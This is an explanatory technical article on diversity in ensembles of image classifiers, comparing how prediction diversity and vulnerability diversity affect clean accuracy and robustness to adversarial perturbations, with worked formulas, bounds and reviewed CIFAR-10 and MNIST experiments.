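# Prediction diversity and vulnerability diversity in ensembles: what each does for accuracy and for robustness

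## Ensembles, adversarial attacks and the two kinds of diversity

An ensemble is a group of machine-learning models that perform the same task, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one prediction. Engineers build ensembles mainly because the combined prediction is usually more accurate than a typical member's. Accuracy improves when the members make their mistakes on different ordinary images. Researchers have also tried ensembles as a defence against people who alter images to make a model misclassify them. The defence works when the alterations that mislead one member do not mislead the rest, because the ensemble can then still give the right answer.

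Most experiments on this subject use image classifiers and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. The classifiers are mostly ResNets, neural networks with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. The number in a name such as ResNet-20 is the number of layers.

### How averaging works

An image classifier returns a probability for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest one. The usual ensemble takes the plain average. For K members with outputs F₁ to F_K, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, write the ensemble's output as

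F(x) = (1/K) · [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_K(x)].

Suppose three members of an ensemble classify a picture of a cat. Two of them give "cat" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third gives "cat" 0.2 and "dog" 0.8. The average for "cat" is about 0.57, so the ensemble is right although one member is wrong. If all three had given "dog" the highest probability, "dog" would also have had the highest average.

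The same holds over a whole test set. Take three classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of images, and let the majority decide. If their errors are statistically independent, two or more of them are wrong together on only 2.8% of images. If they all fail on the same images, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the second and third models have added nothing but computing cost. Real ensembles fall somewhere between. (For squared error there is an exact formula, in which the ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus a term for their disagreement.)

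The simplest way to get members that differ is to train the same network several times. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced *deep ensembles*, in which each network starts from different random weights and sees the training data in a different order. According to *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), five networks are enough in practice, and the computation and memory required grow in proportion to the number of networks. But nothing in this procedure encourages the networks to differ. Pang and colleagues point out that independently trained networks may end up with similar predictions or similar internal features, in which case averaging them gains little.

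### Adversarial examples and the ways of making them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model or ensemble classifies correctly. It is a poor guide to how the model behaves on deliberately altered images. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person.

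The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. In its most common version, it caps the change to any single pixel value, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight steps. Budgets vary by dataset. Researchers often allow 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of black-and-white handwritten digits, and results under the two budgets are not comparable.

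The standard method of attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point within the budget, computes how the model's error changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that makes the error larger. After each step it pulls the image back inside the budget, and it repeats this some tens of times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

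xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))],

where L is the model's loss (its error, as training measures it), y the true label, α the step size and Π the operation that returns the image to the permitted range. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses lay close together. This is evidence that attacks which use only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though it does not rule out rare, much worse perturbations.

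PGD needs the gradient, so the attacker must have access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access, including to the weights. If the target is an ensemble, this covers every member, and the attacker can search for one perturbation that raises the error of the members' average prediction.

A transfer attack needs much less. The attacker computes the adversarial example on another model, the surrogate, and then uses it against the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes two ways to obtain a surrogate. The attacker can train one on their own data, though the examples may not transfer to the target. If the target answers queries, the attacker can instead train the surrogate to imitate those answers, which makes transfer more likely. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used the second method against commercial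 image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, they produced adversarial examples that Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made for one model that also fool another. Papernot and colleagues measured it on MNIST by splitting the training set into five parts with no images in common and training one neural network on each. For every pair of networks, at least 49% of the examples made for one also fooled the other. For logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier, the transfer rate was above 94%.

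They also tested an ensemble of five very different classifiers that predicted by plurality vote: a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Examples made only for the logistic regression fooled the ensemble 44.14% of the time, partly because the support vector machine and the decision tree misclassified 91.43% and 87.42% of them. So members can be built very differently and still share weaknesses. These attacks had large budgets and used an easy dataset, and the numbers do not carry over to CIFAR-10, but later work has found the same pattern there.

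### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

The explanation that most of the work on diverse ensembles builds on comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an image into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the picture is. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature useful if it correlates with the label:

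E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

A useful feature is robust if it stays useful even after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse that relationship. People do not notice such patterns, but standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label.

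To show that non-robust features exist and matter, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features were useful. They took an image, say of a dog, picked another class, say "cat", added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 63.3% when they had picked the new classes at random and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule (such as labelling every dog "cat"). Training on the normal data gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

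The lower figure is the stronger evidence. With random labels, a little information may leak in through robust features, as Gabriel Goh showed in a reply to the paper. Under the fixed rule, the robust features point to the wrong class, so leakage would lower the score on the ordinary test set.

Transfer then follows with few further assumptions. Non-robust features are in the data, so networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses such a feature misleads every network that relies on it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from those images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This result fits the theory, though five designs are a small sample.

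Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for causes other than non-robust features, and cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that exploit no useful feature and do not transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural ones are. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose an explanation based on overlap between features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, but the features then overlap, and an attacker can push many of them slightly so that the overlaps add up to a large error. When they changed the amount of overlap in small artificial networks, vulnerability changed with it. In a ResNet-18 they showed only the reverse, that robust training went with less overlap. They also write that the field has no consensus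 on the mechanism. For ensembles, the measured finding that attacks transfer holds whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters more for clean accuracy, because it bears on what a model must give up to lose a weakness.

Adversarial training can lower a model's accuracy on ordinary images. At each step, the method computes adversarial examples against the current model and trains the model to classify them correctly. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, this stops the model from relying on non-robust features, which had helped it classify ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on ordinary images with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

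In return, it kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, and 45.8% under a twenty-step one. Its accuracy under seven-step transfer attacks depended heavily on the surrogate. It kept 64.2% when the surrogate was a separately trained copy with the same defence, and 86.0% when the surrogate had only standard training.

Attacks may still transfer between the members of an ensemble of adversarially trained models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that, at a larger budget of 16/255, examples made on one adversarially trained model did more damage to other adversarially trained models than to standard ones. The paper explains that adversarial training leads models to learn similar robust features, which gives them a common weakness.

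### Prediction diversity and vulnerability diversity

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes another route to robustness, using an ensemble. Each member can keep its non-robust features, and the accuracy they bring, as long as different members rely on different ones. Each member is still easy to fool on its own, but the hope is that a perturbation aimed at one will leave the others correct, so that the average stays correct too.

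We therefore need to distinguish two properties that are both called diversity. Prediction diversity is how much the members' outputs differ on clean inputs. The outputs compared can be the predicted classes, which determine which images each member gets wrong, or the full lists of probabilities. Pang and colleagues, for example, encourage members to agree on the correct class but differ in how they rank the wrong ones. Vulnerability diversity is the degree to which perturbations that fool one member fail to fool the others. To measure it, one attacks each member separately and counts how often the resulting examples fool the others; the lower this transfer rate, the higher the vulnerability diversity. Yang and colleagues defined a measure of vulnerability diversity that training can increase directly.

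The literature does not always distinguish the two kinds of diversity, partly because researchers have pursued both to improve robustness. *Learning from Peers* (2025) names diverse outputs and low transferability of attacks between members as the two main directions in training robust ensembles. An ensemble can in principle have either property without the other.

| Prediction diversity (clean inputs) | Vulnerability diversity (perturbed inputs) | What the ensemble would look like |
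|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Near-copies: the members err on the same ordinary images, and one perturbation fools them all. |
| High | Low | The members err on different ordinary images, but an attack on one usually fools the others. |
| Low | High | The members give almost the same answers on ordinary images, but each has its own weak points. |
| High | High | The members err on different ordinary images, and attacks on one seldom fool another. |

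Models can agree on nearly every ordinary image, as in the third row, and still differ, because agreement on test images doesn't determine how they behave on other images. They may also agree for different reasons. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies collections of models that are almost equally accurate on the same data, and notes that such models can rely on different features or draw different boundaries between the classes. This makes the third row plausible but doesn't prove that training can produce such models, since equally accurate models can still give different answers.

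High vulnerability diversity also doesn't protect against every attack. It concerns perturbations computed on one member and tried on another, but a white-box attacker can target all the members at once. Making a network avoid the features that other members use might also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images, because its capacity is limited. What is the benefit of each kind of diversity, and how much does each reduce clean accuracy?

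## Theory: what each kind of diversity can change

The benefit of prediction diversity on clean inputs is simplest to calculate for regression, where each member outputs a number and its error is the squared distance from the correct value. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) derived the exact formula in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*.

### The formula for squared error

Call the correct value y, the members' outputs F₁ to F_K, and their average F. One member's deviation from the correct value splits into two parts:

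Fᵢ − y = (Fᵢ − F) + (F − y).

Square both sides and average over the members. The product of the two parts drops out, because the deviations Fᵢ − F sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(F − y)² = average of (Fᵢ − y)² − average of (Fᵢ − F)².

The left side is the ensemble's error. The right side is the average member error minus the ambiguity, Krogh and Vedelsby's term for the spread of the members' predictions around their average.

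Suppose the correct value is 1 and two members output 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their mean output is 0.9, and each lies 0.3 away from it, so the spread is 0.3² = 0.09. The ensemble's squared error is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, which matches the direct calculation, (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01.

Because the spread is never negative, the ensemble's error is never higher than the average error of its members, but it can be higher than the best member's. If the target is 1.0 and two members output 1.0 and 0.6, the first has no error, while the ensemble has a squared error of 0.04.

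The formula also implies that prediction diversity can help less when the members are more accurate. The ensemble's error cannot fall below zero, so the spread cannot exceed the average member error. A similar limit applies to classifiers. Two that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of images.

Krogh and Vedelsby concluded, "We want the networks to disagree!", as long as the individual errors do not grow. In one experiment they trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave, withholding a different part of the 200 training examples from each to make them differ. With 40 examples withheld from each network, the ensemble's error was the same as with none withheld, so the extra disagreement roughly made up for the smaller training sets. Under other settings the error rose or fell, and they could not say when the method would help.

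Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the formula to many other losses, and to the average over all the training sets that one might have drawn:

expected ensemble loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the error that no model could avoid. A member's bias is the loss of its central prediction over many training runs, and its variance is how much single runs scatter around that prediction. Diversity enters the expected loss with a minus sign, but a change that raises diversity often changes bias and variance too. More diversity is therefore certain to lower the expected loss only if the other terms stay fixed.

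Adding members satisfies this condition. When Wood and colleagues added more decision trees of the same kind to an ensemble that predicted house prices in California, average bias and variance stayed constant, and the whole improvement came from diversity. Changing the members can also change their bias and variance. On MNIST, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100, but the larger networks made the better ensemble because they had lower bias and variance. Wood and colleagues therefore reject the common aim of "maximising" diversity and treat it as one part of a trade-off.

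### From squared error to accuracy

No equally simple formula exists for accuracy, which only counts whether each answer is right or wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that, whatever the rule for combining the members, the difference between the average member's error rate and the ensemble's depends on the correct labels as well as the members' outputs.

The amount of disagreement among members' outputs doesn't determine whether voting helps. Suppose three members vote "cat", "cat" and "dog". If the picture shows a cat, voting helps, because a third of the members are wrong but the ensemble is right. If it shows a dog, voting hurts, because only two thirds of the members are wrong but the ensemble is wrong too. Any measure of disagreement calculated from the outputs is the same in both cases.

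Such losses can add up over a test set. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 10% of images, and whenever one errs, exactly one other errs too. The majority is then wrong on 15% of images, which is worse than any member. If no two erred on the same image, the majority would make no mistakes. A measure of disagreement computed without the labels cannot show whether the members err on different images.

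Networks learn by reducing a smoother quantity than the error rate, usually the cross-entropy loss. For one image this is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. If an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, then

−ln(average of pᵢ) = average of (−ln pᵢ) − ln(A/G),

where A is the ordinary average of the members' probabilities for the correct class and G is their geometric mean (for two members, the square root of the product). A is never smaller than G, so here too the ensemble's loss is never above the members' average loss. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, call the subtracted term the Jensen gap and use it as their measure of prediction diversity.

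Wood and colleagues point out that this term, unlike the spread in the squared-error formula, depends on the label, because calculating it requires knowing the correct class. To get a label-free term for cross-entropy, the ensemble must combine its members' probabilities by a geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one.

Loss and accuracy can also respond differently to the same change. Suppose a picture shows a cat. One member gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, and another gives "cat" 0.4 and "ship" 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average gives "cat" 0.4, "dog" 0.3 and "ship" 0.3, so the ensemble is right. The Jensen gap is still zero, and the ensemble's loss equals each member's loss, because the members agree on the probability of the correct class. Pang and colleagues encourage this sort of disagreement.

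### Members that are already confident and right

Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's loss is −ln 0.99, or 0.010. Lowering one member's probability to 0.70 to increase diversity reduces the average to 0.845 and raises the loss to 0.168. The table compares this with a pair of members whose predictions are uncertain.

| Probabilities for the correct class | Average member loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss |
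|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 and 0.70 | 0.183 | 0.015 | 0.168 |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.693 |

For the confident pair, the Jensen gap rises by 0.015 while the average member loss rises by 0.173. For the unsure pair, a large difference does not raise the average member loss, and it lowers the ensemble's loss by more than 40%.

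The reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1. In the regression example, one member was too high and the other too low, so their errors partly cancelled. A member that gives the correct class 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01, so it can barely compensate for another member that moves down. Even with the members as far apart as an average loss of 0.010 allows, at 1 and about 0.98, the ensemble's loss is only 0.00005 below that average.

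Abe and colleagues use this to argue that encouraging prediction diversity should hurt ensembles of large classifiers, because most of their predictions are both confident and correct. A training method cannot limit the extra disagreement to images the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, because that would require knowing in advance which test images those are. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so diversity can improve more of their predictions. Regression ensembles of any size should avoid the problem, because their outputs have no upper limit. Abe and colleagues then tested the argument on nearly 600 trained ensembles.

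However, this argument is about the loss, and accuracy is less sensitive. An ensemble whose two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70 still gives the right answer. It makes a mistake only when another class has a higher average probability than the correct one. Moderate pressure towards diversity may therefore reduce an ensemble's confidence well before it reduces its accuracy.

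### What changes under attack

Vulnerability diversity appears in none of these formulas. When we apply them to clean inputs, every term concerns outputs on those inputs. Two ensembles whose members give the same clean outputs therefore have the same clean accuracy, however differently the members respond to perturbations. If training for vulnerability diversity lowers clean accuracy, it does so by changing the members' clean outputs.

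The squared-error formula also holds at a perturbed input, since its derivation doesn't require a clean one. When an attack fools one member and leaves the rest correct, the spread at that input is large, and averaging helps as it does on an ordinary image. In this sense vulnerability diversity is prediction diversity on attacked inputs, with the difference that an attacker chooses them.

An invented example, not meant to model real images, shows how the two kinds of diversity can differ. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to the label plus some noise. Member A outputs x₁ and member B outputs x₂. The ensemble outputs their mean, and a positive output predicts the label +1.

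If the noise in the two features is identical, x₁ and x₂ are equal on every clean input. A and B then always agree, so prediction diversity is zero and the ensemble is exactly as accurate as each of them. Suppose an input has label +1 and x₁ = x₂ = 1, and an attacker can change each feature by at most 1.5. An attacker who computes the gradient of A finds that only x₁ affects its output, and lowers x₁ to −0.5. A then gives the wrong label, but B still outputs 1, so the mean is 0.25 and the ensemble is right.

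This protection holds only for budgets between 1 and 2. Below 1, the attack does not fool even A, and above 2, the mean turns negative although B is still right.

The protection also depends on which model the attacker uses. A white-box attacker who targets the ensemble lowers both features to −0.5, and both members fail. A transfer attacker gets the same result from a surrogate that uses both features. The ensemble computes (x₁ + x₂)/2, as a single model with both features might. With a separate limit on each feature, a white-box attacker needs a budget just above 1 to fool either the ensemble or A alone. If the budget instead limited the total (Euclidean) length of the perturbation, the attacker would need about 1.41 for the ensemble and 1 for A, a modest gain in robustness.

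Most ensembles average their members' probabilities, so the number of members matters. In an ensemble of two, if one member is fully confident in the wrong class, the other cannot correct the error. Suppose there are two classes, and an attack makes A give the wrong class a probability of 1, while B still gives the correct class 0.99. The correct class then averages 0.495, and the ensemble is wrong. Adding a third member that also gives the correct class 0.99 raises the average to 0.66, and the ensemble is right.

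The noise in the two features need not be identical. In the next table, the noise in each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and only the correlation between the two varies.

| Correlation of the noise | Accuracy of each member | Accuracy of the ensemble | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 87.6% | 0.25 |
| 0 (independent) | 84.1% | 92.1% | 0.50 |

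B ignores x₁ in every row, so a perturbation computed on A never changes B's output. Vulnerability diversity is the same in every row, while prediction diversity and the ensemble's clean accuracy both increase down the table. When the noise is independent, giving the members different features produces both kinds of diversity.

In the last row, splitting the two independent features between A and B also makes each member less accurate. Each reaches 84.1%, while a single model that used both features would reach 92.1%. Averaging A and B recovers the full eight percentage points because their outputs are simple sums. Neural networks that average probabilities are not guaranteed to recover all of the loss.

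### Bounds on how often attacks transfer

In the example, A's gradient points along x₁ and B's along x₂. These directions are orthogonal, so an attack on A does not affect B. *TRS* (2021) examines how far this reasoning holds for neural networks, and gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that an attack transfers from a model F to a model G. The attack is targeted, meaning it aims for a particular wrong class. It transfers if both models classify the clean input correctly and both give the attacker's class after the perturbation. The budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

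The lower bound is

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − [η(F) + η(G)] − [ε(1 + α) + c(F)(1 − α)] / [c(G) + ε] − [ε(1 − α) / (c(G) + ε)] · √(2 − 2s).

- α limits how often the attack fails on F, the model on which the attacker computed it: the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − α.
- η(F) and η(G) are the clean risks, meaning the models' error rates on clean inputs. They lower the bound because an image that either model already misclassifies does not count as a transfer.
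- s is the smallest gradient similarity: the lowest cosine, over all inputs and labels, of the angle between the gradients of the two models' losses. It is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for orthogonal ones. As s rises, the last term shrinks and the guaranteed amount of transfer grows.
- c(F) and c(G) compare the change in each model's loss under the attack with the length of its gradient. They also contain the smoothness β, defined so that the gradient of a β-smooth model changes by at most β times the distance moved. A small β means a smooth model, and β = 0 a linear one.

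Only s measures a relationship between the two models, since the other terms describe each one separately. The bound is too loose to predict transfer rates. If F and G are the same model, every successful attack transfers, but the formula gives at most zero. This is because c(F), a maximum over inputs, is then at least as large as c(G), a minimum, so the term containing both constants cancels 1 − α.

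The upper bound is easier to interpret:

P(transfer) ≤ [ξ(F) + ξ(G)] / [m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²].

- ξ(F) and ξ(G) are the models' average losses on clean inputs (the paper's "empirical risk").
- m is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's class on clean inputs, and so measures how far the models are from giving that answer before the attack.
- B is the greatest length that the gradients can have.
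- S is the largest gradient similarity over all inputs and labels.

The bound applies only when the denominator is positive, and thus only to small budgets.

If S is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, the square root √((1 + S)/2) is the cosine of half that angle. No perturbation can be closer than half the angle to both gradients, so it loses some of its effect on at least one of the models. For orthogonal gradients, half the angle is 45 degrees, and its cosine is 0.71. An attacker who aims halfway between them therefore keeps 71% of the full effect on each model, so orthogonal gradients give only modest protection against someone who attacks both.

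An example with invented numbers gives a sense of how much gradient similarity and smoothness affect the upper bound on transfer. Let both clean losses be 0.1, with m = 2, εB = 0.5 and βε² = 0.1. The bound is 22% with parallel gradients (S = 1) and 19% with orthogonal ones (S = 0). If the gradients stay orthogonal but β is six times larger, meaning the models are less smooth, the bound rises to 37%. At twelve times the original β, the denominator is negative and the bound no longer applies.

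So orthogonal gradients alone are not enough, because a gradient describes a model only in the immediate neighbourhood of an input, and an attack moves some distance away. *TRS* illustrates this with two decision boundaries that run very close together although they are at right angles almost everywhere. They resemble two staircases with tiny steps along the same diagonal, shifted so that one runs level wherever the other rises. A perturbation large enough to cross one boundary will usually cross the other. If the models are smooth, their gradients cannot turn so quickly, so orthogonality at the input is still informative at the edge of the perturbation budget. *TRS* also turns the two conditions, orthogonal gradients and smoothness, into a training method.

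Both bounds allow accurate models to have different weaknesses, and lower clean loss reduces the upper bound. Any loss of clean accuracy would have to come from meeting the other conditions. For example, a network that has to stay smooth may be unable to fit fine patterns that help it classify ordinary images.

### Models of nearly equal loss

The bounds apply to two given models and don't establish whether equally good models with different weaknesses exist. Hsu and colleagues study this question using the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. Their main theorem on robustness is about linear models, which classify an input by the sign of a weighted sum w · x.

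Suppose an attacker targets the best model, with weights ŵ, under a Euclidean budget ε. The most damaging perturbation moves every input a distance ε directly against ŵ and its correct label. Another model w has a margin y(w · x), which is positive when its answer is right. Under this attack its margin falls by

ε · ‖w‖ · cos θ,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ the angle between w and ŵ. At θ = 0 the attack has its full effect on w, and at 90 degrees it has none.

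For the exponential loss, e^(−margin), and weights of length 1, the attack multiplies the loss of w by e^(ε cos θ). With ε = 1, the loss grows by a factor of 2.72 for a model parallel to the attacked one and 1.65 for a model at 60 degrees, and stays the same for a model at 90 degrees. Members A and B above are at 90 degrees to each other, and they are equally accurate when the noise is identical.

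The theorem does not show that the Rashomon set contains models at large angles, since that depends on the data. If only one direction in the inputs carries information about the label, all good linear models have to point roughly that way.

Hsu and colleagues add a bound that holds for any classifiers. On a set of attacked inputs, the error rates of two models cannot differ by more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. A model can therefore withstand an attack that succeeds against another only if the two disagree on the attacked inputs. Disagreement on clean inputs may not help. Their example is a set of models whose class boundaries are parallel shifts of one another. These models disagree about inputs between their boundaries, but the same direction of attack works against all of them. They have prediction diversity but little vulnerability diversity, the reverse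 of A and B with identical noise.

In their experiments with small decision trees, the two kinds of diversity rose together. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data also better withstood attacks aimed at that tree.

The theorem on angles does not carry over directly to neural networks. A linear model has the same gradient direction at every input, so one angle is enough to describe how two linear models are related. A network's gradient changes direction between inputs, so two networks' gradients can be orthogonal at one image and nearly parallel at the next. In the notation of *TRS*, linear models have β = 0, the case in which orthogonality is most informative. The theorem also assumes an attack on only one model, and Hsu and colleagues do not claim that any measure of diversity protects against every attacker who adapts to it.

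### Redundant features and spare capacity

Vulnerability diversity can leave clean accuracy unchanged only if the data contain more than one adequate set of features. Suppose that in the two-feature example x₂ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the label. A still scores 84.1%. If training keeps B from using x₁, B does no better than chance, and mixing its output with A's lowers the ensemble's accuracy to 76.0%. An attack on A would still leave B's output unchanged, but that output would not help predict the label.

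Redundancy can also be partial. If six features with independent noise are divided among three members, two for each, every member reaches 92.1% accuracy, while a model with all six would reach 99.3%. The three together also reach 99.3%, but only if averaging works as well as it does for simple sums. Dividing a fixed set of features among more members makes each member weaker and the ensemble more dependent on averaging.

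The network must also be able to learn the alternatives. If another member already relies on the patterns that reduce the loss fastest, the network has to find others, which may be harder to learn or take more neurons to represent. A small network may not have the spare capacity to do this without losing accuracy. None of the results above contains a term for network size, so experiments are needed to find out how much capacity is enough.

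### Are shared features the right explanation?

Different features can produce different weaknesses only to the extent that weaknesses come from features. Nakkiran (2019) argues in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that many are instead bugs, meaning faults in one trained classifier that correspond to nothing in the data, and gives a method for producing them.

PGD, in its targeted form, lowers the attacked model's loss for the attacker's chosen class. Nakkiran added a second goal. He trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for a perturbation that lowered

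L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct class),

where f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the ten others. The perturbation should therefore fool f and leave the others correct. He then tried the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search. With a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD reached the target class on the attacked network 99.6% of the time and on the new one 52.1% of the time. For Nakkiran's perturbations, the figures were 98.6% and 0.8%.

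These perturbations also contained almost nothing that a new network could use to classify normal images. Nakkiran repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, which trained a network on perturbed images with the wrong labels. The network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly, well above chance, while the one trained on Nakkiran's examples classified 2.5% correctly. The second network had mostly learned the wrong labels it was given, and answered with the shifted label 75.9% of the time.

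He also built a task in which, he argues, no non-robust features exist. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the images have wrong labels. A linear classifier can solve the task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. In this task, the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels, and the network could be made robust without giving up any useful feature.

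Nakkiran's last criticism is that every dataset has non-robust features under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. This makes the definition less informative about real data. It also means that there are always functions that agree on clean inputs but respond differently to perturbations, though training may not find them.

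Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their claim covered only some adversarial examples, including those that standard attacks find. They took Nakkiran's result as support for the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer were also the ones a new network could not learn from.

The reply seems right for transfer attacks. Examples that exploit a bug in one member do not transfer anyway, and shared features help explain those that do. Giving members different features can therefore still reduce transfer, though a white-box attacker may be able to exploit bugs in several members at once.

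Nakkiran's figures also show that the transfer rate depends on the attack. Even between networks of the same design and training, it was 52.1% with one attack and 0.8% with another. When a training method lowers the transfer rate of PGD examples, the members may have learned different features, or each may have acquired new bugs that PGD finds first. In the second case, an attacker who targets all the members can still exploit the features they share.

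## Experiments that train members to predict differently

Prediction diversity worked well for weak models long before deep ensembles existed. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of simple tests on its features, and a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. *Bagging* uses this sensitivity by training each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. A *random forest* also restricts which features each tree can use. Both steps make the individual trees worse but make their errors differ more. Abe and colleagues note that random forests generally outperform bagged trees, which outperform single trees.

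In the 1990s, researchers applied the same idea to small neural networks. Their method, negative correlation learning, adds a penalty to a member's loss if its errors correlate with those of the other members. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) explains that for squared error this is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to rewarding the spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula.

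### Measured diversity and the accuracy of the vote

If disagreement helps, an engineer might hope to measure it and choose the most diverse group of classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested ten such measures, all calculated from a record of which inputs each classifier gets right. One of them is the Q statistic. For two classifiers, let a be the number of inputs that both get right, d the number that both get wrong, and b and c the numbers that only one or only the other gets right. Then

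Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc).

Q is positive if the classifiers tend to fail on the same inputs, negative if they tend to fail on different ones, and zero on average if their errors are independent.

Kuncheva and Whitaker first simulated groups of classifiers in which all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally dependent. The measures predicted very well how much a majority vote would improve on the best classifier, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in size, where 1 would mean that the two always rank the groups in the same order.

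The relationship weakened when the pairs could differ. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways three classifiers can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 inputs, and the correlation fell to about 0.5 for nine of the ten measures. In one case the classifiers' errors were negatively correlated, which counts as high diversity, but the majority vote was right on only 17 inputs, one fewer than each classifier alone.

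The relationship between diversity and improvement was much weaker with real classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 groups of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, giving each classifier in a group different features. The correlations between diversity and the majority vote's improvement over the best individual classifier were between 0.17 and 0.38 in absolute value. For two of the diversity measures, more diverse groups improved less. Bagging gave similar results on two other datasets, with average correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

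The double-fault measure, the share of inputs that two classifiers both get wrong, did much better in some of these tests. For bagged neural networks on one dataset, its correlation with the accuracy of the vote was 0.95 in absolute value. But classifiers that make few errors also share few, so the measure partly reflects their individual accuracy.

Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that the motivation for building diverse classifiers was sound, but that nobody yet knew how to measure diversity in a way that helps build better ensembles. They also noted that voting improved little on the best classifier in the tumour experiment, and such small differences are hard to predict with any measure.

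### Deep ensembles without added diversity

According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), the randomness in training a standard deep ensemble is usually enough to make the averaged prediction more accurate than any member's. Bagging helps trees but often makes deep networks worse, according to the review of earlier work in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025). *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that bagging may not help. A likely reason is that each network loses more than a third of its distinct training examples, while random starting weights already make the networks differ without reducing their accuracy.

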